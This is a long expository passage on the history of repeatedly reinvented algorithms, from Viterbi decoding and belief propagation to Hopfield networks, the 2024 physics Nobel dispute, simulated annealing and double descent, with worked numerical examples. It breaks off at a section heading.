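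David Forney, an engineer at a small company called Codex, drew the possible histories as a *trellis*, a diagram with one column of states for each moment. He saw that Viterbi's algorithm finds the exact shortest path through the trellis, which makes it the best possible decoder, and he telephoned Viterbi to say that he had been too modest. In 1968 Jim Omura pointed out that the algorithm was *dynamic programming*, a method control theorists already used to solve a long problem by solving shorter versions of it first. Jerry Heller's simulations at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1968 and 1969 showed that a code with only 64 states gave a gain of about 6 decibels, which means the same reliability with about a quarter of the power. By 1971 Linkabit, a company Viterbi had helped to found, had a working decoder for two million bits per second.

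Forney had already proved the Viterbi algorithm optimal when he reinvented it while working on a different problem. In about 1969 he devised an error-correcting routine for a Codex modem in which neighbouring symbols interfered with each other. He recalls that it took him a while to see that the routine was a streamlined form of the Viterbi algorithm.

In Kiev, Taras Vintsyuk wanted to recognise spoken words, but people never say a word twice at the same speed, and they stretch some sounds more than others. He used dynamic programming to pair up the moments of two recordings, in order, to minimise the total difference between them. Engineers now call this dynamic time warping. Hiroaki Sakoe and Seibi Chiba of NEC in Japan developed it independently at about the same time, according to Furui (2005), in *50 Years of Progress in Speech and Speaker Recognition Research*, and Vintsyuk's work remained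 largely unknown in other countries until the 1980s. Language alone doesn't explain this, because the Soviet journal that published his paper, *Kibernetika*, also had an English edition.

Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch compared proteins, which are chains of amino acids, to find similarities that might indicate a common ancestor. Evolution inserts and deletes amino acids as well as changing them, so a biologist has to decide where to leave gaps. Robert Wagner and Michael Fischer had the same problem with text. They wanted the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other, then

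D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j−1) + c, D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 )

where c is 0 if the two current letters match and 1 if they do not. The three options are to match or substitute the letters, to delete one, and to insert one. For the strings ACG and AG, the distances are:

| | nothing | A | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **nothing** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **AC** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **ACG** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

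The bottom right cell gives the answer, one deletion.

Logarithms connect the edit distance to the machine with two states. If the program replaces every probability with its negative logarithm, products become sums and the largest probability becomes the smallest total weight. Viterbi's algorithm then finds the path with the smallest total weight through a trellis, and the edit distance is the smallest total weight of any path through a grid. Both calculations use the same recurrence and carry it out in the same way, though the grid has a different shape and its weights need not come from probabilities.

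The case for seven independent inventions is weaker than the list suggests. Sankoff's paper names Needleman and Wunsch and presents a faster version of their method, so it builds on their work. Needleman and Wunsch's procedure looked back along a whole row and column at each cell, so its running time grew with the cube of sequence length, while Sankoff's grew with the square. More importantly, several inventors had a common source. Richard Bellman had named dynamic programming and published a book on it in 1957, and Vintsyuk cited that book in later work. The speech researchers knew the general principle and worked out separately how to apply it. Viterbi seems to have reached his algorithm without the principle, since it was Omura who pointed out the connection to dynamic programming.

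Kruskal's survey appeared in 1983 in a book he edited with Sankoff, which covered spelling correction, speech, geology, error-correcting codes and birdsong. Researchers still use different names for these algorithms. Jurafsky and Martin note that language researchers say "Viterbi" when the problem involves probabilities and usually "dynamic programming" when it does not. Forney wonders whether the history would have been different if people had called the algorithm dynamic programming from the start, which would at least have helped control theorists recognise it sooner.

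### Adding up the paths

The summing version has a forward and a backward pass, and statisticians call it the forward-backward algorithm. Leonard Baum and his colleagues developed it in the late 1960s at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, which did cryptographic research for the US government. They wanted to learn a model's probabilities from data without seeing its states. Their procedure starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses the two passes to estimate how often the model was in each state and made each switch between states. It then computes new probabilities from those estimates and repeats. People call the whole procedure the Baum-Welch algorithm, after Baum and his colleague Lloyd Welch.

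According to Furui, hidden Markov models were understood mainly at IBM, the Princeton institute and the company Dragon Systems until the mid-1980s, when wider publication brought them into nearly every speech laboratory.

Coding engineers call the same two passes BCJR, after Lalit Bahl, John Cocke, Frederick Jelinek and Josef Raviv, who published them in 1974 as a way to minimise errors in individual symbols. The algorithm probably reached coding at least partly through people who knew Baum's work. The four worked at IBM, where Jelinek led speech research, and Welch had presented a version for convolutional codes with two colleagues in 1972. Gottfried Ungerboeck is more likely to have worked independently. According to Forney, he found both the summing and the maximising algorithm in his thesis while studying how to undo distortion on a communication line.

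### Tracking a quantity that varies continuously

A ship's position is a number rather than one of two states, so the sum over states becomes an integral. In general a computer can only approximate this integral, except when the motion is linear and all the errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. Spreading out a bell curve, or multiplying two of them, gives another bell curve, so the program only needs to store an average and a *variance*, which measures the uncertainty.

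Suppose a navigator puts the ship 10 kilometres along its course, with a variance of 3. In the next hour it should travel 5 kilometres, and unknown currents add 1 to the variance. The prediction is then 15 with a variance of 4. A radar fix gives 17, also with a variance of 4. The filter corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference, called the gain:

gain = 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5

new estimate = 15 + 0.5 · (17 − 15) = 16

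The new variance is (1 − 0.5) · 4 = 2. The correction has the same form as Widrow and Hoff's rule, but here the two variances determine what fraction of the error to remove.

This is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in Baltimore in 1960. Like the forward sums above, it first spreads the estimate over the possible moves and then multiplies by the evidence. MIT's *Tutorial on Factor Graph and Belief Propagation* derives it this way. A later version, the Kalman smoother, adds the backward pass. For bell curves, the average is also the most probable value, so maximising and summing give the same estimate and control engineers never needed two algorithms.

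In Moscow, the physicist Ruslan Stratonovich had approached the same problem more generally. His papers of 1959 and 1960 described how the probability of a hidden state changes as noisy observations come in, for almost any kind of motion. Kalman's equations are the special case with linear motion and Gaussian errors, and some of them appeared in Stratonovich's papers before the two men met at a conference in Moscow. Kalman derived his filter by geometric projection, while Stratonovich worked with conditional probabilities, and this difference, together with the dates, makes independent reinvention likely. Stratonovich's theory was more general, but Kalman's version was the one engineers could program, which helps to explain why the filter is known by Kalman's name.

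Neither man was the first to estimate a moving quantity recursively. The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele had described a similar procedure in 1880, and Peter Swerling, an American radar engineer, published another in 1958. Stratonovich also has a claim to the forward-backward algorithm, because his 1960 paper on what he called conditional Markov processes contains both recursions for discrete states and appeared several years before Baum's group published. The journal had an English edition, so Baum's group could have read the paper, but there is no sign that they did.

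### Gallager's forgotten decoder

The hidden quantities need not form a chain. In a *low-density parity-check code*, for example, the transmitter adds extra bits so that certain groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. "Low-density" means that each group is small and each bit belongs to only a few groups. Robert Gallager invented these codes in his doctoral work at MIT and published a book on them in 1963.

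His decoder passes probabilities back and forth between bits and groups. In a group of three bits, for example, the signal might suggest that the first bit is a 1 with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.2. The group must contain an even number of 1s, so the first bit is a 1 only if exactly one of the other two is. Based on the signal for those two bits, the probability of that is 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.26. The decoder combines this with the signal's 0.6 by multiplying the odds, 0.26/0.74 and 0.6/0.4, which gives odds of about 0.53, or a probability of about 0.35. Its guess for the first bit therefore changes from 1 to 0. Every group does this for each of its bits, and the bits pass their revised probabilities to their other groups. The process repeats until every group has an even number of 1s or the decoder stops without a solution.

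Coding theorists largely set the method aside for thirty years. The usual explanation is that the codes work best when they are thousands of bits long, which was too much for the computers of the 1960s. This is less convincing for the 1980s, when computers were far faster. Researchers also had other interests, especially codes built from algebra. Forney recalls that in 1970, seven years after Gallager's book was published, several speakers at a Florida workshop worried that coding had reached a dead end. The meeting became famous as the "coding is dead" workshop. A few people continued Gallager's work, including Viktor Zyablov and Mark Pinsker in Moscow in the 1970s and Michael Tanner in California in 1981.

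Interest revived after 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima in France presented *turbo codes*. These combine two simple codes, whose decoders exchange probabilities over several rounds. Turbo codes came very close to the Shannon limit, the theoretical maximum rate for sending data reliably over a noisy channel. David MacKay and Radford Neal in Britain and Canada, and Niclas Wiberg in Sweden, then returned to low-density parity-check codes like Gallager's and found that they performed about as well. MacKay and Neal credited Gallager in a 1996 paper, so the rediscovery of his codes was partly a rediscovery of his book. Fifth-generation mobile phones now use low-density parity-check codes for their data.

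In the 1980s Judea Pearl, an AI researcher in Los Angeles, developed the same message passing while studying how a program could reason from uncertain evidence, for example from symptoms to diseases. He represented the possible causes and effects as a network in which each node sends its neighbours a summary of the evidence on its own side. He called this *belief propagation*, and it gives exact probabilities when the network has no loops. Gallager's decoder was twenty years older, but nothing in how Pearl developed the method suggests that he drew on coding theory. By 1998 coding theorists had recognised turbo decoding as an instance of Pearl's algorithm. Some of the decoders they derived from it had already been found by trial and error, and others were new.

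### One diagram for all of them

In 2001 Frank Kschischang, Brendan Frey and Hans-Andrea Loeliger published *Factor Graphs and the Sum-Product Algorithm*, which gives the common form. A *factor graph* is a drawing of a large product of small functions, with one kind of node for the variables and another for the functions, or factors. A line joins each factor to the variables it depends on. For the machine and its sensor, the factors are the starting probabilities, the probabilities of staying or switching, and the probabilities of each reading. In a parity-check code, a factor equals 1 if its group contains an even number of ones and 0 otherwise.

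Two rules then cover everything:

- A variable sends each factor the product of the messages it has received from its other factors.
- A factor sends each variable the sum, over all values of its other variables, of the factor times the messages from those variables.

The probability of each value of a variable is proportional to the product of all the messages the variable receives. In the example, the middle state receives (0.37, 0.13) from the past, (0.8, 0.2) from its own reading and (0.26, 0.74) from the future, with A listed first. Their product is (0.07696, 0.01924), the same pair as before, which again gives A a probability of 80%.

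| Algorithm | Hidden quantities | Shape of the graph | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward, BCJR | states from a list | chain | sum |
| Viterbi | states from a list | chain | maximum |
| Kalman smoother | numbers with Gaussian errors | chain | integral |
| Pearl's belief propagation | causes and effects | tree | sum |
| Gallager's decoder | transmitted bits | many loops | sum |

Wiberg had already reached much of this unification in his 1996 dissertation, where he defined general summing and maximising algorithms and showed that, on a trellis, they become BCJR and an equivalent of Viterbi's algorithm.

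The diagram also explains why so many people found the same algorithm. On a chain, the past affects the future only through the present, and anyone who wants exact answers without listing every history has to use that fact. The natural way to do so is to take common factors out of the sum, which leaves little to choose except the operation. Nothing similar constrained the notation or the name, so these differ between the fields.

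Calling these methods "one algorithm" still overstates their similarity in some respects. Viterbi's algorithm makes only a forward pass and stores the surviving histories, whereas the general maximising algorithm passes messages both ways. Ungerboeck had missed the forward-only form, and Forney thinks engineers would never have adopted the two-way version so widely, because a receiver has to decode data as they arrive. Alignment fits less neatly, because a factor graph fixes in advance which quantities interact, whereas alignment has to find which letters correspond. It belongs to the family because it uses dynamic programming. The Baum-Welch procedure uses the two passes to estimate its counts, but the step that computes new probabilities from those counts is not message passing. Designing a good code, which was half of Gallager's contribution, also requires more than the message-passing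 rules.

### Loops and the Bethe approximation

On a graph without loops, message passing finishes after a fixed number of steps and gives exact answers. On a graph with loops, a message can return to its source and be treated as new evidence. Suppose one reading makes state A four times as probable as state B, so that A has a probability of 80%. If the program counts that reading twice, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%.

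The algorithm may then never settle. If it does, its probabilities can be wrong and, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, will generally be overconfident. Both problems are worst when the graph has many short loops. A code designer can choose a graph whose loops are nearly all long, so that a message weakens before it returns, but someone modelling a physical system or a disease has to accept whatever loops the subject contains. This difference helps explain why belief propagation worked so well in coding while researchers in other fields long considered it unsuitable for most graphs with loops. Merging variables into larger ones can remove loops, but the number of combined values grows exponentially with the size of the merged group, which eliminates the computational saving.

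Physicists had a theory of what the algorithm computes in this situation. They describe a system in equilibrium by its *free energy*, which is its average energy minus its entropy, a measure of disorder, in units where the temperature is 1. If p is the true probability distribution and b is any guess at it, then

F(b) = F(p) + D(b‖p)

where D is a measure of the difference between b and p that is never negative and is zero only when they agree. Minimising F would therefore recover p exactly, but a full distribution over a thousand two-valued variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. In 1935 Hans Bethe, who was studying how atoms arrange themselves in alloys, worked with small neighbourhoods instead. In modern terms, his approximation keeps a separate guess for each factor's group of variables and for each single variable, and adds up their energies and entropies. A variable that belongs to three groups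 would have its entropy counted three times, so the approximation subtracts it twice.

In work published from 2000 onwards, Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss showed that the points where belief propagation can settle are exactly the stationary points of Bethe's free energy, where a small change in the estimated probabilities leaves the energy unchanged to first order. On a tree, Bethe's approximation and the algorithm are both exact. On a graph with loops, according to MIT's tutorial, such a point always exists, but the algorithm may not reach it because a round of messages does not necessarily lower the free energy.

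About half a century before Pearl, Bethe had the quantity that belief propagation implicitly tries to make stationary, but he did not invent the algorithm, since he had no messages and nothing to decode. The mathematical equivalence between the two methods proved useful because physicists had since improved Bethe's approximation. Gabrié (2019), in *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks*, reviews several of the later methods, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, and shows how they are related to message passing. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss turned a 1951 refinement by Ryoichi Kikuchi, which uses larger overlapping neighbourhoods, into *generalised belief propagation*. This algorithm passes messages between groups of variables and is often much more accurate when the loops are short.

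## What had statistical physics worked out about learning and memory?

Like Bethe's approximation, other ideas from physics turned out to apply to learning machines. Physicists had the mathematics of a memory that recalls a whole pattern from part of it, and a general method for searching huge numbers of arrangements. Both spread quickly once the right paper appeared. By 1990 physicists could also explain why a model can get worse and then better as it grows, but most machine learning researchers did not hear of this for almost thirty years.

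### Energy and magnets

An *energy function* assigns a number to each possible arrangement of a system. Physical systems tend to lose energy, as a ball does when it rolls downhill and stops at the bottom of a valley, so a system is likely to end up at one of the function's low points.

The standard example is the *Ising model* of a magnet, which Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising analysed in a 1925 paper. Each atom is a tiny magnet, or *spin*, that points up (+1) or down (−1). The product of two neighbouring spins is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they don't. The energy is minus the sum of these products, so it is lowest when all the spins point the same way, which makes the whole metal magnetic. Heat flips spins at random, and enough heat destroys this alignment.

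In the 1970s physicists became interested in *spin glasses*, alloys in which some pairs of spins have lower energy when they agree and others when they disagree. In a group of three spins, for example, every pair might have lower energy when its spins disagree. But if the first spin is up and the second is down, the third has to agree with one of them. A large spin glass has many such conflicts, and its energy function has many local minima.

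### A memory made of valleys

A network can use these valleys as memories. Suppose three units, each at +1 or −1, have to remember the pattern (1, −1, 1). The weight between two units is the product of their values in the pattern:

w₁₂ = 1 · (−1) = −1

w₁₃ = 1 · 1 = 1

w₂₃ = (−1) · 1 = −1

This is a form of Hebb's rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when they are repeatedly active together. The energy is that of a spin glass, with a weight for each pair:

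E = −(w₁₂s₁s₂ + w₁₃s₁s₃ + w₂₃s₂s₃)

The network now starts from a damaged copy of the pattern, (1, 1, 1). Each unit in turn computes the weighted sum of the other two units' values and takes the sign of that sum, or keeps its current value if the sum is zero.

1. The first unit's sum is −1 + 1 = 0, so it stays at 1.
2. The second unit's sum is −1 − 1 = −2, so it flips to −1.
3. The third unit's sum is now 1 + 1 = 2, so it stays at 1.

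The network has recovered (1, −1, 1), and the energy has fallen from 1 to −3.

The energy never rises in this procedure. The terms that involve a given unit add up to minus its value times its weighted sum, and setting the unit to the sign of that sum makes this quantity as low as possible. Since the number of arrangements is finite, the network eventually stops changing. The argument holds only if the weight between two units is the same in both directions and the units change one at a time. If two units joined by a weight of −1 both start at 1 and change together, they flip to −1, then back to 1, and never settle.

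The program stores several patterns by adding up the weights for each, which makes the patterns interfere with one another. With 100 units and ten random patterns, the pattern being recalled contributes 99 in the right direction to each unit's sum, while the other nine together add a random amount, typically about 30. Storing more patterns increases the interference until recall fails.

### Nakano, Amari, Little and Hopfield

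Kaoru Nakano in Tokyo had a working associative memory by 1971. Nakano and Nagumo (1971), in *Information Processing Using a Model of Associative Memory*, described the "Associatron", which recalled a whole entry from part of it without searching the entries one by one. They simulated 180 neurons on a computer, tried the network on simple concept formation and game playing, and built a trial version with 25 neurons in hardware. The paper appeared in English at an international AI conference, and Nakano published the model in an American engineering journal the following year.

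Shun-ichi Amari, who had proposed gradient training for many-layered networks in 1967, worked out the theory in 1972. He also published in English, in an American computing journal. A companion paper, *Pattern Learning by Self-Organizing Nets of Threshold Elements* (1972), gives conditions under which a network stores many patterns as stable states, or stores a sequence in which each pattern leads to the next. It presents this analysis as a theoretical basis for the Associatron, so Amari's work and Nakano's were not independent.

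In Finland, Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972) described a memory that stored pairs of items using similar sums of products. It was one of several linear memories, which have no thresholds. Given a blend of two stored items, a linear memory returns a blend of the two answers, whereas a network with thresholds usually settles on one.

The Stanford physicist William Little argued in *The Existence of Persistent States in the Brain* (1974) that a lasting pattern of activity in a network of neurons is directly analogous to long-range order in an Ising system, a model of magnetism. The neurons in his model all updated together, with some randomness, and he was interested in the exact timing of their signals.

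John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology and Bell Laboratories, combined earlier ideas in the form that became famous. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) used Hebb's rule for the weights, let the units update one at a time at random moments, and proved with an energy function that the network must settle. He described the symmetric case as "isomorphic with an Ising model". In tests with 100 units and five patterns, recall was almost always exact. With fifteen patterns, about half the patterns ended with fewer than five wrong units and the rest ended far from where they started. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. In a network of 30 units holding five patterns, he could corrupt up to five units and still recover the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time.

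Amari has said that a model identical to Hopfield's had already been published in Japan. He is right about the memories. Both models use the same formula, and they have the same stable states. An arrangement is stable if no unit's weighted sum would change that unit's state, whether the units update together or one by one. The models differ in how they reach the stable states, because Amari's units update together and can get caught in a cycle. The energy function and the measurements of capacity were new in Hopfield's paper.

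Hopfield probably reached the model without Amari's 1972 paper, though the evidence is weaker than it is for Widrow and Hoff's independence of Kaczmarz. He cited two later papers by Amari, from 1977 and 1978, but neither the 1972 paper nor Nakano. The 1977 paper has "association" in its title, so Hopfield knew that Amari worked on the subject. But he took the recipe for the weights from another physicist, Leon Cooper, whom he cited for it, so he didn't need Amari's version. He also cited Little and saw only "limited formal similarity" between Little's model and his own.

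### How Hopfield's paper brought physicists in

Hopfield's paper attracted physicists almost at once, while Amari's had attracted few in the ten years it had been available. Okada (2025) recalls in *2024 Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry* that many statistical physicists with no previous connection to brain research entered the field because Hopfield's model resembled a spin glass.

Hopfield had written for physicists. His example of a memory was a reference to a 1941 article by Kramers and Wannier, which the network should be able to complete from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". Physicists would have recognised the article as a classic on the Ising model. The timing also helped, because most of the theory of spin glasses dates from after 1975. A physicist who had come across Amari's paper in 1972 would have had few tools to apply to it.

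In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used one of those tools, the *replica method*, to calculate the capacity of Hopfield's network. The method averages over random weights by studying several copies of the same system at once. They found a limit of about 0.14 patterns per unit, close to Hopfield's estimate. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner used the replica method to calculate that a perceptron can classify about two random examples per weight. This was a rediscovery, since Thomas Cover had obtained the same answer by other means in the 1960s, but her method could also solve problems that his could not. By 1999 Yoshiyuki Kabashima and David Saad were applying the replica method to low-density parity-check codes, which Gallager had invented.

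Amari benefited too. He and Kenjiro Maginu developed a theory of how recall in Hopfield's network unfolds over time. The replica method could not describe this process because it applies only to systems in equilibrium.

### The dispute over the 2024 Nobel Prize

In October 2024 Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) cites Hopfield's associative memory, a later version with continuous values, and his work with David Tank on using such networks to solve optimisation problems. For Hinton, it mainly cites the Boltzmann machine and the use of a simplified version in the 2000s to train networks with many layers. The Boltzmann machine gives each arrangement of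 its units a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where T acts as a temperature.

The document treats precursors unevenly. It states that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" backpropagation, and cites Linnainmaa and Werbos. It makes no similar statement about the associative memory. It cites Nakano, Amari and Little only by number, in a group reference for a sentence about models inspired by magnetic systems. That description fits Little but not Amari, who came to the subject from mathematical engineering and the perceptron.

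Many people in Japan objected. *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* quotes an *Asahi Shimbun* editorial, "Japanese researchers should also have won", and a reminder from the Japanese Neural Network Society not to forget the country's pioneers. Amari was milder. In *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari*, Amari (2024) congratulated both winners, credited Hopfield with drawing theoretical physicists into the field, and said that the field's origins lay "in part" in Japan. In an interview for Science Portal's *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, he explained that he had considered claiming the origins outright for Japan but thought this would be disrespectful to predecessors such as Rosenblatt.

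Jürgen Schmidhuber made the harshest criticism. Ciavarella, writing on a mechanics forum, quotes him as calling the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" because, he said, the winners had republished methods from Ukraine and Japan without citing the originals. In a longer version, sent to a mailing list under the heading *IAIFI Research Panel*, Schmidhuber traces the network to Lenz and Ising and credits Amari with making it able to learn.

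Schmidhuber is right that Amari came first and that Hopfield did not cite Amari's 1972 paper. But "plagiarism" is a much stronger claim, and there is no direct evidence that Hopfield had seen the paper. Schmidhuber also uses the word for unintentional cases, which others would call independent reinvention. His argument that Ising had the network's "architecture" in 1925 has the same weakness as calling Kaczmarz a pioneer of machine learning, since Ising was trying to explain magnetism, not store information.

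Some people also complained that the work was not physics. Science News' *The discovery of tools key to machine learning wins the 2024 physics* (2024) reports surprise that a physics prize had gone to what people usually regard as computer science, and the committee's reply that the techniques used methods from physics. That is a good answer for Hopfield's network and the Boltzmann machine, which both rest on an energy function, but not for backpropagation.

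Okada concludes that the prize does not follow a first-to-invent principle. The official wording supports him, since the prize was given for work that "enabled" later machine learning. The case for Hopfield is strong by that standard because his paper led to so much other work. The committee could still have stated plainly that Amari had the model ten years earlier, just as it acknowledged the precursors of backpropagation. Amari received the Kyoto Prize, another major award, in 2025.

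### Simulated annealing

A network that can only lower its energy stops at the first local minimum it reaches. This suits memory recall, but it is a poor way to find the lowest minimum. Metalworkers have long dealt with a similar problem by annealing, which means heating the metal and cooling it slowly so that its atoms have time to escape from poor arrangements.

*Simulated annealing* does the same for any problem with a quantity to minimise, such as the length of a delivery route. The program treats that quantity as an energy and repeatedly tries a small random change, such as reversing part of the route. It always accepts a change that lowers the energy. If a change would raise the energy by Δ, the program accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is an artificial temperature that it gradually reduces. At T = 4, a change that lengthens the route by 2 kilometres has a 61% chance of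 acceptance. At T = 0.5, the chance is below 2%. The search therefore explores widely at first and rarely accepts an increase by the end.

Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues at Los Alamos published the acceptance rule in 1953 to simulate matter at a fixed temperature, and Martin Pincus applied it to optimisation in 1970. The idea of cooling an artificial system to solve a practical problem then appeared at least three times.

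Armen Khachaturyan, Svetlana Semenovskaya and Boris Vainshtein, in the Soviet Union, came first. They wanted to find the positions of atoms in a crystal from X-ray measurements, which record the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase (where its peaks fall). Without the phases, they could not calculate the positions directly. In papers from 1979 and 1981, they treated the mismatch between the measured and predicted intensities as the energy of an imaginary collection of atoms, and looked for the arrangement the atoms would reach as the temperature fell. The first paper appeared in a Soviet crystallography journal with an English edition, and the second in *Acta Crystallographica*, which crystallographers read worldwide.

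Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi at IBM published *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* in *Science* in May 1983. They used the method to divide circuits between computer chips, to place and wire components, and to solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Kirkpatrick was an expert on spin glasses, and Hopfield had cited his work on the subject the year before. Vladimír Černý, a physicist in Bratislava, had applied the same procedure to the travelling salesman problem. His article is dated January 1985, but he had already described the work in a university report in 1982.

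Kirkpatrick's group and Černý almost certainly reached the same idea and algorithm independently, though both started from the Metropolis rule, much as the speech researchers in Kiev and Japan both started from Bellman's dynamic programming. The Soviet group was first with the general idea of solving a data problem by cooling, but it presented this as a technique for crystals, so someone who needed to lay out a chip had no reason to look there. The IBM paper gave the method a name, applied it to several unrelated problems and appeared in a journal that scientists in every field read. Hinton and Sejnowski soon used annealing in the Boltzmann machine, and Hopfield and Tank similarly lowered an effective temperature in their optimisation networks.

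### Why test error can peak and then fall

*Test error* is a model's average error on data it did not see in training. Textbooks long taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as the number of parameters grows. A model with too few parameters can't represent the pattern in the data, and one with too many also fits the *noise*, the random errors in the measurements. In *double descent*, the curve rises to a peak where the number of parameters equals the number of data points, then falls a second time.

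A model with one weight and one training example shows the cause. Suppose the true answer is always 0, but a measurement error makes the training example read 1 at an input of 0.1. To fit it, the model needs 0.1 · *w* = 1, so *w* = 10, and it predicts 10 for a new input of 1. Only this value of *w* fits the data exactly, and it turns an error of 1 into an error of 10.

Suppose the model now has a second input number, which happens to be 1 for this measurement. Many pairs of weights fit the data perfectly. If the program picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, as Kaczmarz's projection does when it starts from zero, the squared length of the input is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, so the weights are 0.1/1.01 and 1/1.01, or about 0.10 and 0.99. For a new input of (1, 1), the model predicts about 1.1 instead of 10, because the extra parameter lets it fit the measurement with smaller weights.

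More data also helps. If the one-weight example gains a second, correct measurement, with input 1 and target 0, no weight fits both measurements exactly, and the best compromise is *w* = 0.1/1.01, or about 0.1. The error is worst when there is just enough data to determine every parameter, and it shrinks with either more or less data.

For larger models there is a formula. Take *n* data points and *N* parameters, with inputs drawn independently from a bell curve of variance 1 and noise that also has variance 1. On average, the noise adds *N*/(*n* − *N* − 1) to the squared test error when *N* is smaller than *n* − 1, and *n*/(*N* − *n* − 1) when *N* is larger than *n* + 1. With 100 data points:

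| Parameters | Squared error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

The formula leaves out the error from missing the true pattern. This error falls at first as parameters are added, which produces the first descent. Beyond the peak it can grow again, because choosing small weights shrinks the true pattern along with the noise. With 200 parameters and 100 data points, the model recovers on average half of a pattern that is spread evenly over all its inputs. Whether the second descent ends lower than the first therefore depends on the data.

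The peak is also easy to remove. *Regularisation*, a common precaution, adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. In the first example, a penalty equal to the squared weight changes the solution from 0.1/0.01 to 0.1/(0.01 + 1), or about 0.1, the same value the second measurement gave. According to *What causes the test error?* (2020), later researchers proved that the best choice of penalty eliminates double descent in a linear regression model.

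### What physicists had published by 1990

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces double descent to 1989, when F. Vallet and two colleagues published experiments in *Europhysics Letters* with classifiers that used the smallest-weight solution, which they called the pseudo-inverse. They held the number of parameters fixed and added data. The error fell, rose to a peak where the number of data points equalled the number of parameters, and fell again. They also showed that some regularisation helped.

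In 1990 Manfred Opper, Wolfgang Kinzel and two colleagues supplied the theory. They worked with the ratio α = *n*/*N* and let the model become infinitely large, as physicists do with magnets. They proved that in certain settings the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction. Adding data and removing parameters both raise α, so they move a model along the same curve. More data can therefore make a model worse, if it brings α closer to 1. By the formula above, noise causes about a hundred times as much error in a model with 100 parameters when there are 98 data points as when there are 50.

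Pattern recognition researchers in the Netherlands and Lithuania followed this up. In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin showed that adding random, meaningless inputs could improve a classifier at the peak. In 2000 Duin published curves for real data, plotted against the number of inputs, that Loog and colleagues find quite similar to the ones that became famous in 2019. Several of these papers also reported methods with no peak, including the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

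This group called the effect "peaking". *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) warns that the same word also describes a different effect, in which adding inputs to a classifier eventually makes it worse. So even someone who knew the word could have found the wrong literature.

### Rediscovery and a name

The effect returned to machine learning in the late 2010s, when neural networks with far more parameters than training examples were common and the U-shaped curve could not explain why they worked. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) gives the order of events. Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe observed the peak in 2017, in simple linear networks and in networks that read handwritten digits. Stefano Spigler and colleagues, several of them physicists, studied it next. Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal then named it "double descent" in a 2019 article in the *Proceedings of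 the National Academy of Sciences*.

Belkin's group believed that earlier researchers had overlooked the effect and speculated about why, which is good evidence that they did not know the papers of 1989 and 1990. Loog and colleagues corrected them in a letter to the same journal, and Belkin's group published a reply. Even people who looked for the precursors took some time to find them. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* traces the effect in simple models back only to 1995, six years too late.

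Loog and colleagues also say that the 2019 findings go "significantly" beyond the earlier ones. The physicists had studied linear models and idealised data. Belkin's group found the same curve in two-layer neural networks and in random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and proposed it as a general replacement for the textbook picture. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended it to modern image and language architectures later in 2019. They also found a version over training time, in which a single network's test error rises and then falls again. To cover both versions, they measured a model's complexity by the largest number of examples that its training procedure could fit almost perfectly. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) points out that this number grows with both training time and the number of parameters.

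It is less clear how much double descent matters in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because ordinary training habits, such as stopping early, suppress it. It has been more useful as a correction to theory. Researchers also continue to encounter it in new settings. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (2026) concerns fast approximations to computationally demanding physical simulations. It cites both Vallet's paper and Opper's, so researchers who need this earlier work have begun to find it.

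Distance between the fields does not fully explain the delay. Opper and Kinzel were among the physicists who had taken up neural networks in the 1980s. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also lists a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues among the early presentations of the effect, and LeCun was one of the best-known neural network researchers of the time. But the result had no use in 1990, because few people trained models with more parameters than data, and those who came near the peak could remove it with a little regularisation. Hopfield's readers, by contrast, could start calculating right away.

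## What did Soviet researchers have, and when was it taken up elsewhere?

During the 1960s, researchers in Moscow, Leningrad and Kyiv developed kernel methods, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, a theory of how many examples a learner needs, and the momentum method that now speeds up neural network training. Most of this appeared in English almost immediately, but Western machine learning researchers took decades to use much of it and reinvented some of it in the meantime.

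### Rival laboratories

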